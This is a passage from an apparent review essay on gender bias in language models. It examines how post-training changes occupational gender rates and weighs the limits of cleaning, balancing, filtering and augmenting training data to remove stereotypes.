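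The narrowing isn't universal, though. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) reports that some models are more varied than the text they should resemble on some datasets. It also cites evidence that some model families lose most of their variety when they learn from example answers, and others during preference training. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) cites a study by Liu that attributes the loss of variety to preference training alone.

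In OLMo 7B, the base model favoured men in most occupations, and post-training raised women's share in most of them. If sharpening were the main effect of post-training on gender, women's share in the OLMo models should instead have risen in the jobs where the base model already favoured women and fallen in the others.

### Four stages of OLMo 3

Gadhia and colleagues provide the most detailed evidence on post-training and gender. They compared the OLMo 3 base model with the version produced by each of its three post-training stages. Each version wrote about fictional workers, with and without university degrees, in 15 occupations. Half of the 19,200 narratives came from prompts that stated the worker's gender, and the rest came from prompts that left the model to supply it.

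Another language model then labelled each worker in the second half as male, female or neither. Counting pronouns would have worked badly because many of the narratives are in the first person. When the researchers tested the model on the narratives with a stated gender, its labels matched that gender 90.5% of the time.

Every stage of post-training made women more likely than in the base model. The last two columns below apply the ratios to two hypothetical occupations.

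| Stage | Odds of a woman, relative to the base model | 95% interval | If the base rate were 10% | If the base rate were 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After example answers | 2.31 | 1.72–3.11 | 20% | 70% |
| After preference training | 2.77 | 1.65–4.65 | 24% | 73% |
| After rewards on checkable tasks | 3.14 | 2.14–4.62 | 26% | 76% |

Most of the change occurred during training on example answers. The researchers describe a steady increase at each stage, but the intervals overlap heavily, so the later increases are much less certain than the first.

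Occupation still mattered far more than training stage. Compared with artists, the odds of a woman were 8.21 times as high for secretaries, 7.40 times as high for nurses, 0.14 times as high for programmers and 0.006 times as high for carpenters. The odds were more than a thousand times as high for secretaries as for carpenters, while all of post-training tripled the odds and a university degree doubled them.

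The researchers conclude that post-training added women across occupations but left the base model's stereotypes in place. Their regression alone can't establish this, because it gives each occupation a single value for all four stages and so assumes that the gaps between occupations stay the same. The rates for each occupation at each stage are better evidence. The overall share of women rose substantially, but heavily male jobs such as carpentry remained the least likely to have a woman in them.

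When the gender was stated, post-training also changed how much the content varied among stories written from the same profile. In the base model, stories about women were slightly more varied than stories about men. Post-training made the stories about men more varied by 0.69 to 0.99 standard deviations, depending on the stage. For women, the increase was 0.27 after the example-answer stage and not clearly different from zero after the later stages. The post-trained models' stories about women were therefore about half a standard deviation less varied than those about men. This difference didn't appear when the model chose the gender.

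Post-training also made the stories less positive in tone, with a smaller drop for women than for men. The same training made women more common and, when the prompt asked for a woman, made the stories about her relatively more alike. A single measure of gender bias would miss most of these changes.

### Why word counts don't explain the shift

The number of women in the example answers does not seem to explain the first jump. Gadhia and colleagues counted about 2.41 million female words and 2.24 million male ones in that dataset, a surplus of only 7.7%. They also found that workers in most of the 15 occupations appeared more often as male than as female. A model that moved towards those rates should have written about more men in most jobs.

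As with OLMo 7B, part of the jump may come from the prompts. The base model continued an unfinished narrative that began with words such as "The carpenter is", while the three post-trained versions all received the same instruction to write a narrative. The prompts therefore can't explain any differences among the post-trained versions. Giving all four versions the same unfinished narrative would show how much of the jump remains.

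The researchers also left out narratives in which the worker's gender was unclear. Suppose a base model wrote about 50 women and 50 men, and after training it wrote about 50 women, 22 men and 28 people of unclear gender. The odds of a woman rather than a man would rise from 1 to about 2.27, even though the number of women stayed the same.

The count of occupations has its own limitation, because the researchers labelled gender in the users' messages, whereas developers usually train a model only on the responses. If a user mentions a male engineer and the response is a story about a female one, the count would record a man even though the model learned to write about a woman.

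Even a perfect count of the responses might not predict what a model writes, because a small group of examples can have a large effect. In *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, Hamilton and Mimno (2026) collected 20,000 stories from four current models, including one from the OLMo family. They found that 88.3% contained at least one of 11 words, including "lighthouse" and the names Elias, Mara and Elara. In OLMo 3's post-training data, only 3,053 of 78,958 stories contained any of these words. The name Elias was about 46 times as frequent in the models' stories as in those training stories.

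Hamilton and Mimno didn't measure gender, but a name usually implies one. Elias alone appeared in 26.5% of the stories, so overusing a few stock characters can change a model's gender rates considerably. In the OLMo 3 prompts, the model had to fill in missing details such as a name. If training had made a few women's names especially likely, the share of women could have risen far more than the data's 7.7% surplus would suggest. The stock words were also more common in the stories used for preference training (8.0%) and for rewards (10.9%) than in the stories among the example answers (3.0%). The researchers speculate that training favours the safest stories, since many of the others contain adult content or copyrighted characters, but they leave this for later work.

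In preference training, a model learns from the contrast between an accepted answer and a rejected one. Thaler and colleagues examined the answer pairs used to train the final version of OLMo 7B. Both the accepted and the rejected answers contained more male words than female ones, but the average imbalance was smaller in the accepted answers (12.8%) than in the rejected ones (20.4%). Training on such pairs can therefore push a model towards female words. Someone who counted words only in the accepted answers would expect a push towards male words.

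The example answers for OLMo 7B were 61% male, closer to an even split than Dolma, which fits the increase in women after that stage. But the match was poor for individual sectors. Installation and repair was 52% female in the example answers, yet manual jobs were among those where women's share grew least.

These explanations could all be partly right. The shift in OLMo 3 roughly matches the effect of a constant reward for women, which would multiply the odds by the same factor in every occupation and leave the order of the occupations unchanged. But most of the shift came before preference training, from a stage that uses cross-entropy loss on example answers. In theory, that stage should move the model towards the rates in those answers. To test whether it did, researchers would have to count the gender of workers in the example answers that most resemble the prompts, as in the captions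 study of image generators.

### Hidden estimates of competence

Changes in output also don't show what has changed inside the model, which is one of Resnik's reasons for doubting post-training. In *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?*, Fuentes and Mueller (2026) studied two Gemma 2 models and Llama 3 8B, looking for a case in which a user's gender affects a model internally but doesn't affect its answers.

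The researchers recorded the models' internal activity for statements by experts, such as "I've studied this topic in depth for years", and for statements by beginners. The difference between the two averages gave them a direction for expertise. A model's expertise score for the user is how far its activity lies along this direction. Adding the direction made the models' answers more complex, and subtracting it made them simpler. Activity along the direction can also influence decisions. In a hiring task, Gemma 2 2B accepted 49.6% of candidates normally, 74.6% when the researchers added the direction and 24.8% when they subtracted it.

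The researchers then asked the models professional questions in 20 occupations and added a phrase such as "I'm a woman" or "I'm a man". In their summary, they state that gender, race and socioeconomic status affect the expertise score even when the outputs show no disparity. The detailed results for gender are weaker, with no significant difference between women and men across all occupations combined. Gaps appeared in particular occupations, but they varied widely by occupation and model, and with so many comparisons some would arise by chance.

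The hiring task gave no clear sign of a hidden gender bias either. The researchers put names that suggested different genders and races on the same 111 CVs. Gemma 2 9B accepted 78.4% of Black women and Black men, 76.6% of white women and 80.2% of white men. The largest gap, between white men and white women, was four CVs. The expertise scores didn't differ significantly either.

The study is therefore good evidence that a model can store an estimate of a user's competence and act on it, but only suggestive evidence that gender changes this estimate. It also measured the answers only by sentence length and word difficulty, and a model could patronise a user without changing either. Fuentes and Mueller found that training on instructions generally raised the expertise scores but left the order of the demographic groups much the same, which suggests that any differences from pretraining can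 survive later training.

### More than one corpus and more than one objective

A released model is trained on several datasets with several objectives, and a decoding rule then selects its words, although the dispute over "the data or the objective" usually assumes one dataset and one objective. Suppose "she" appears 70% of the time after some occupation in a corpus, and pretraining copies this rate exactly. Preference training with a reward advantage of 0.1 for "she" and a β of 0.1 raises the rate to 86%, and sampling at a temperature of 0.7 then raises it to 93%. Comparing the output with the corpus would show 23 points of amplification, even though next-token prediction added none of it. If the same reward advantage favored "he", the final rate of "she" would be 45%, and the stereotype would seem to have vanished.

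Zhang and colleagues attribute the sharpening in post-training to the data, specifically raters' preference for typical text, whereas earlier work blamed the training method. Their formula gives both a role, because the sharpening depends on α/β. If raters had no preference for typical text (α = 0), there would be no sharpening. With that preference held fixed, 70% becomes 84% when β equals α, but only 73% when β is five times as large. Developers could therefore reduce the effect by changing either the ratings or the objective.

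This limits what we can learn from the nurses that commercial models invent. GPT-4o's heavy skew towards women could come from its pretraining corpus, amplification during pretraining, preference training or a low temperature. GPT-5's milder skew doesn't show that its pretraining was less biased. Evidence about next-token prediction has to come from base models, preferably from their probabilities, but otherwise from text sampled at temperature 1 with no tokens discarded.

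## What cleaning and balancing the data can and cannot remove

If a skew in the training corpus leads a base model to favour "she" after "nurse", developers could try to remove the skew before training. The three main ways to do this are to delete offensive text, to balance how often women and men appear, and to break the link between gender and role, so that "she" is as common around carpenters as around nurses.

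Deleting offensive text does the least to remove gender stereotypes about occupations, because most sentences that link a job with a gender are inoffensive. A toxicity filter would keep "The nurse adjusted her cap," for example. Trhlik and colleagues reduced bias in a small model by deleting toxic sentences, but this method leaves inoffensive stereotypes in the corpus.

Balancing the totals can leave every stereotype intact. In the invented corpus below, "he" and "she" each appear 2,000 times.

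| Occupation | "He" | "She" | Share of "she" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nurse | 100 | 900 | 90% |
| Secretary | 200 | 800 | 80% |
| Engineer | 800 | 200 | 20% |
| Carpenter | 900 | 100 | 10% |
| All four | 2,000 | 2,000 | 50% |

A model that reflected this corpus exactly would have no overall preference for either pronoun, but it would still call nine nurses in ten "she". Balancing the totals can therefore remove a male default without weakening any occupational stereotype. Removing the link between gender and role would require an even split in every row.

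The same thing happens in real data. *Mind the GAP* (2018) introduced a gender-balanced set of passages for testing whether programs can work out whom a pronoun refers to. *Datasets for Fairness in Language Models* (2025) found that few sentences in the set linked female pronouns with technical or authoritative professions, despite the even split. The survey traces these associations to Wikipedia, which is the source of the passages and is also included in many training corpora.

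### How a deleted link can return

Suppose a developer deletes every sentence that contains both "nurse" and "she". The developer also has to delete those with "nurse" and "he", or every remaining nurse with a pronoun would be a man. No sentence now connects nurses with either gender, but a model can still learn the connection through proxy associations, which are indirect links through other words.

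For example, suppose the remaining text describes 60% of nurses as gentle and 40% as brisk. In sentences about other people, "she" makes up 80% of the pronouns near "gentle" and 50% of those near "brisk". A model that guessed a nurse's gender from these adjectives alone would give "she" a probability of

0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.68

The model would reach this figure without ever seeing "nurse" and "she" in the same sentence. Real text offers many more clues of this kind, including names, hobbies, workplaces and similar jobs. Brunet and colleagues found signs of this indirect route in newspaper text.

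If a developer deletes the sentences in which a pronoun follows "nurse", the model's prediction of that pronoun depends entirely on how it generalises from other words. Cross-entropy loss does not correct the prediction, because the training data no longer contains those contexts. If the developer instead keeps the sentences and adds copies with the pronouns swapped, the corpus contains direct evidence of an even split, and the loss pushes the model towards it.

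*Bias in Bios* (2019) tested how much gender information remained in almost 400,000 online biographies after deleting each person's first name and 11 words such as "she", "his" and "Mr". The researchers trained classifiers to predict the person's gender from the remaining text. The training set had equal numbers of women and men in each of 21 occupations, so the classifiers could not infer gender from occupation alone. A classifier that only checked which words were present was right 65.5% of the time, and a neural network was right 68.2% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. The remaining clues were fairly weak, but so many words correlated with gender that the researchers considered it infeasible to delete them all.

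Those clues also affected decisions. In a separate task, classifiers predicted each person's occupation. With names and pronouns included, one classifier recognised 71% of male surgeons but only 54.5% of female ones. Deleting the names and pronouns narrowed such gaps without much loss of accuracy. However, the classifier still tended to recognise women more easily in jobs with more women, and the correlation between the gap and women's share of the occupation fell only from 0.85 to 0.74.

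Newer language models are sensitive to even weaker clues. *Guilt by Association* measured the probabilities that four base models gave to the next word after sentences such as "Someone walked past a cosmetics store." Mentioning an item associated with one gender nearly doubled the odds of that gender's pronoun on average, compared with a neutral sentence about someone walking down a street. When the person shopped at the store or otherwise engaged with the item, the odds rose by a factor of about 2.2. Balancing the pronouns around "nurse" would not remove associations like these between gender and shops, sports or school subjects.

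First names may be an especially important source of gender bias. *Mitigating Gender Bias in Contextual Word Embeddings* (2024) concludes that in embeddings with one fixed vector per word, names carry more gender bias than explicitly gendered words do. Swapping "he" and "she" in the training data without also changing names like "Emily" would therefore leave much of the bias in place.

### Words that stay grouped by gender

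The best-known warning about superficial fixes comes from Gonen and Goldberg (2019), in *Lipstick on a Pig*. They studied two methods for removing gender bias from word embeddings. Both methods define the bias of a word with vector w as

bias(w) = w · (he − she)

which measures how far the word lies towards "he" along the line between the two pronouns. One method edits finished vectors so that this quantity is zero for words that should be neutral. The other changes the loss during training to concentrate gender in a single number in each vector, which users can then discard.

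Gonen and Goldberg took the 500 most male-biased and 500 most female-biased words in the original embeddings, excluding words gendered by definition, such as "mother". They clustered the words into two groups by similarity and checked how well the groups matched the words' original bias. They also trained a classifier on 1,000 biased words and had it predict the original bias of 4,000 others.

| Method | Match after sorting, before and after debiasing | Prediction accuracy, before and after debiasing |
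|---|---|---|
| Editing finished vectors | 99.9% → 92.5% | 98.25% → 88.88% |
| Changing the loss | 100% → 85.6% | 98.65% → 96.53% |

After debiasing, "nurse" was no longer closer to "she" than to "he", but it was still close to "receptionist", "caregiver" and "teacher". The debiasing methods changed how each word related to the pronouns but left most of the similarities among the other words unchanged. Gonen and Goldberg conclude that the methods mostly hide the bias.

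The experiment tested two methods of altering embeddings, both of which learned from a corpus that still contained all its stereotypes, so it isn't surprising that the words stayed grouped. If every gendered word and name in a corpus were swapped and both versions kept, "nurse" and "receptionist" might still be similar because they appear in similar settings, but neither would be closer to "she" than to "he".

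The grouping could still lead to bias later. Gonen and Goldberg worry that a program that sorts CVs could learn from biased hiring records to favor some stereotypically male words, then extend that preference to others in the same group. Post-training could have a similar effect on a language model. If the example answers contained many female receptionists, a model trained on balanced text might start describing nurses as women too.

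Newer experiments have not settled whether cleaning the pretraining data stops a model from grouping occupations by their old gender associations. Trhlik and colleagues trained models from scratch on balanced and filtered text, but they measured bias by checking which of two sentences a model preferred. A model could improve on that test and still group occupations this way. Repeating Gonen and Goldberg's sorting and prediction tests on models trained with and without the cleaning would show whether the grouping remains.

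### What a data fix requires

Hooker argues in *Moving Beyond "Algorithmic Bias Is a Data Problem"* that developers can repair data only if they know in advance which attributes cause the bias and have labels for those attributes and all their proxies. Developers seldom meet both conditions with real datasets.

For occupational gender stereotypes, developers know that gender is the attribute that matters, but labelling it is harder. In "The nurse told the doctor that her shift was over", a program has to work out whether "her" refers to the nurse or the doctor before it can count either as a woman. Swapping every gendered word avoids this problem, because "her" becomes "his" whichever person it refers to. But swapping doesn't label proxies for gender, such as adjectives, hobbies and workplaces associated with one gender, and nobody has a complete list of them.

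Hooker adds that datasets define categories such as race and gender inconsistently, and that people often find the collection of this information intrusive. Arriagada-Bruneau (2026), in *Bias in the Machine?*, uses postcodes to illustrate the proxy problem. Deleting race from records may not prevent discrimination, because residential segregation lets postcodes stand in for race.

Hooker doesn't advise developers to ignore the data, only to consider the model's design as well when they can't guarantee a complete repair.

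### What filters discard

Filters for harmful text can also remove harmless writing about the people they are meant to protect. In *What Are They Filtering Out?*, Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025) applied seven filters to samples of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. They tracked about 128,000 mentions of identifiable people in each sample, and 21.5% of those mentions were of women. The table combines their figures for Western people and people from postcolonial backgrounds.

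| Filter | Men's mentions removed | Women's mentions removed | Women's share afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| List of mostly sexual words | 2.2% | 4.0% | 21.2% |
| Toxicity classifier used for Dolma | 0.3% | 0.9% | 21.4% |
| Similarity to Wikipedia | 15.4% | 12.4% | 22.1% |
| Similarity to pages shared on Reddit | 44.3% | 33.2% | 24.7% |

The word list and the toxicity classifier removed mentions of women two to three times as often as mentions of men, but they removed so little text that women's share hardly changed. The losses were concentrated in certain occupations. Among Western women, the filters most often removed mentions of pornographic actors, although that was not one of the most common occupations in the samples.

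The two similarity-based filters aim to select well-written pages, but they changed the gender balance more, and in women's favour. They were poor at removing harmful text. The Reddit-based filter kept 55% of all sentences and 69.3% of those the harm filters had flagged.

A follow-up study, *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, 2026), suggests that many of the flagged sentences are worth keeping. It examined about 73,000 sentences that at least one of four filters had flagged. The list of sexual words matched 61.4% of the sentences in this sample that mentioned women and 47.3% of those that mentioned men. The rates were 76.8% for transgender people and 48.5% for cisgender (not transgender) people. Because the sample includes only flagged sentences, these figures don't show what share of all writing about each group a filter would discard.

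Two annotators judged 500 sentences and would have kept 88.5% of the content that the filters flagged. That figure may be too high for flagged text in general, because the researchers deliberately included many sentences on which the automatic systems disagreed.

Stranisci and colleagues also describe two studies of filtering from 2021. Dodge and colleagues found that filtering with word lists removed non-pornographic writing by queer people, sex educators and sex workers, along with harmless mentions of identities and body parts. Xu and colleagues showed that similar filtering can make a model perform worse for the affected community. Some of the lost text may contradict gender stereotypes, so deleting it could strengthen those stereotypes.

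Discarding text can reduce a model's general ability too. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) found that large models trained for long enough benefit from text that developers would normally reject as low quality. Filtering still helped when training budgets were smaller. The study didn't measure gender bias, but it suggests that broad deletion does more harm to general ability as models grow.

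### False sentences, lost facts and retraining

Swapping gendered words avoids deleting text but can make it false. Changing "she gave birth to twins" to "he gave birth to twins" produces a grammatical sentence that is almost never true. Swaps can also misstate the gender of historical figures. Developers can exempt such sentences, but they have to find them first.

Balancing the data can also remove true information about the workforce. A simple program that swaps gendered words would turn "Women make up 87% of American registered nurses" into "Men make up 87% of American registered nurses". If the corpus contained both versions equally often, a model trained on it would have no basis for assigning the true one a higher probability. Such a model might describe nurses without a stereotype but be unable to report that most of them are women.

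Balancing the data is harder in languages with grammatical gender. The Spanish for "The nurse was tired" is "La enfermera estaba cansada" for a woman and "El enfermero estaba cansado" for a man. A program has to change the article, noun and adjective together, while leaving "la mesa" (the table) alone because its gender has nothing to do with people. Spanish writers also often have to choose a gender when they name an occupation, so a developer can't simply leave the gender unspecified.

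Every test of a cleaned corpus requires training a model on it. Trhlik and colleagues used small models to reproduce the main trends from Qian and colleagues' rewriting experiment with roughly 800 times less processor time. They also applied six existing debiasing methods to BERT and to their small model, and the changes in bias and ability agreed closely, with a canonical correlation of 0.98. This statistic is based on the weighted combinations of two sets of measurements that agree best, so it tends to be high when there are few cases to compare. Small models can help developers choose which corpus changes to try, but the researchers say that promising changes still need testing on larger models.

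### Which target a cleaned corpus should meet

Developers who rebalance a corpus have to decide what its gender rates should be, and different targets can require opposite changes. Suppose "she" follows a context about nurses 700 times and "he" follows it 300 times. A developer who wanted an even split would add 400 sentences with "he". Matching the 87% of American registered nurses who are women would instead mean adding about 1,300 sentences with "she", which would make the stereotype stronger.

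Augmentation usually aims for an even split between genders. The embedding methods that Gonen and Goldberg tested have a similar aim. One of them treats a neutral word as unbiased if it is equally close to both words in every gendered pair, such as "he" and "she". Supporters of an even split can argue that when a sentence doesn't reveal a nurse's gender, the model shouldn't assume it.

Labour statistics are a suitable target for a developer who wants a model to describe the present workforce accurately. Thaler and colleagues compare OLMo 7B and its training corpus, Dolma, with both an even gender split and American labour statistics. Women were under-represented in Dolma relative to those statistics, so matching the statistics would mean adding text about women in most occupations. That would reduce the male default but preserve the difference in gender balance between nursing and carpentry.

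*Linking Human And Machine Behavior* argues that the target should depend on the task, and that a bias in the data is acceptable if it is essential to a legitimate purpose. The paper borrows the example of hiring firefighters, where a requirement to lift heavy weights leads to a preference for men. But an employer can test lifting directly, so the example justifies using strength as a criterion but not gender.

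Arriagada-Bruneau discusses Jamie Brandon's argument that removing bias from a model "censors out insights" about injustice that analysts could otherwise find and report. This is a good reason to keep an unaltered corpus for research, but a weaker reason to give the public a model that reproduces the stereotypes. Arriagada-Bruneau objects to treating equal statistics as the whole of fairness, and proposes managing bias as a continuing problem that involves institutions and affected communities, because no single correction to the data can settle it.

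Part of the disagreement comes from two meanings of the word "unbiased". Arriagada-Bruneau cites the distinction between a sample that represents its population accurately and one that is free of prejudice. A corpus that perfectly represented English writing would be unbiased in the statistical sense but would still contain many stereotypes.

Developers could balance the genders of nurses in stories while keeping accurate statements about the workforce, since next-token prediction can learn different rates for different contexts. This would preserve more true information than swapping genders everywhere, but a program would need to reliably tell the two kinds of text apart.

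### The case for starting with the data

Trhlik and colleagues argue that changing the corpus is more reliable than correcting a finished model, because corrections come after the model's internal structure has formed and often only mask the bias. Thaler and colleagues also call for work on the data and describe mitigation after pretraining as costly and insufficient.

The claim about cost depends on whether the model has already been trained. If a developer is about to train a model, cleaning the corpus first adds only the cost of processing the text, and every later version can benefit. Retraining a finished model on a cleaned corpus costs far more than another round of post-training. The claim about depth is plausible, but neither team compared early and late fixes on the same large model with tests that would detect proxy associations.

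No developer of a large open model appears to have published a controlled test in 2025 or 2026 of how filtering, rewriting or adding synthetic text during pretraining changed the model's gender stereotypes. Stranisci and Hardmeier surveyed 55 technical reports on language models and found that developers were at first interested in filtering, but later turned to post-training and mostly stopped sharing the details of their filters. Dolma was an exception, since its creators released their methods and checked their toxicity classifier on several dialects of English.

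The closest evidence comes from *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), which studied how text about AI, rather than gender, affects a model's behaviour. It compared removing such text with adding synthetic text that portrays AI positively. Filtering brought only marginal further gains once the positive text was included, and none when the researchers added that text in a final stage of continued pretraining. They judged that these gains didn't justify the complexity of filtering or the risk of losing useful data.

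If gender stereotypes respond in the same way, adding stories about male nurses and female carpenters would work better than deleting stories that fit the stereotype. Cross-entropy loss gives a reason to expect this, because added stories are direct evidence of the rates a developer wants. The developer would have to specify each character's gender when generating the stories, because models such as GPT-5 make most nurses women when the prompt doesn't specify a gender.
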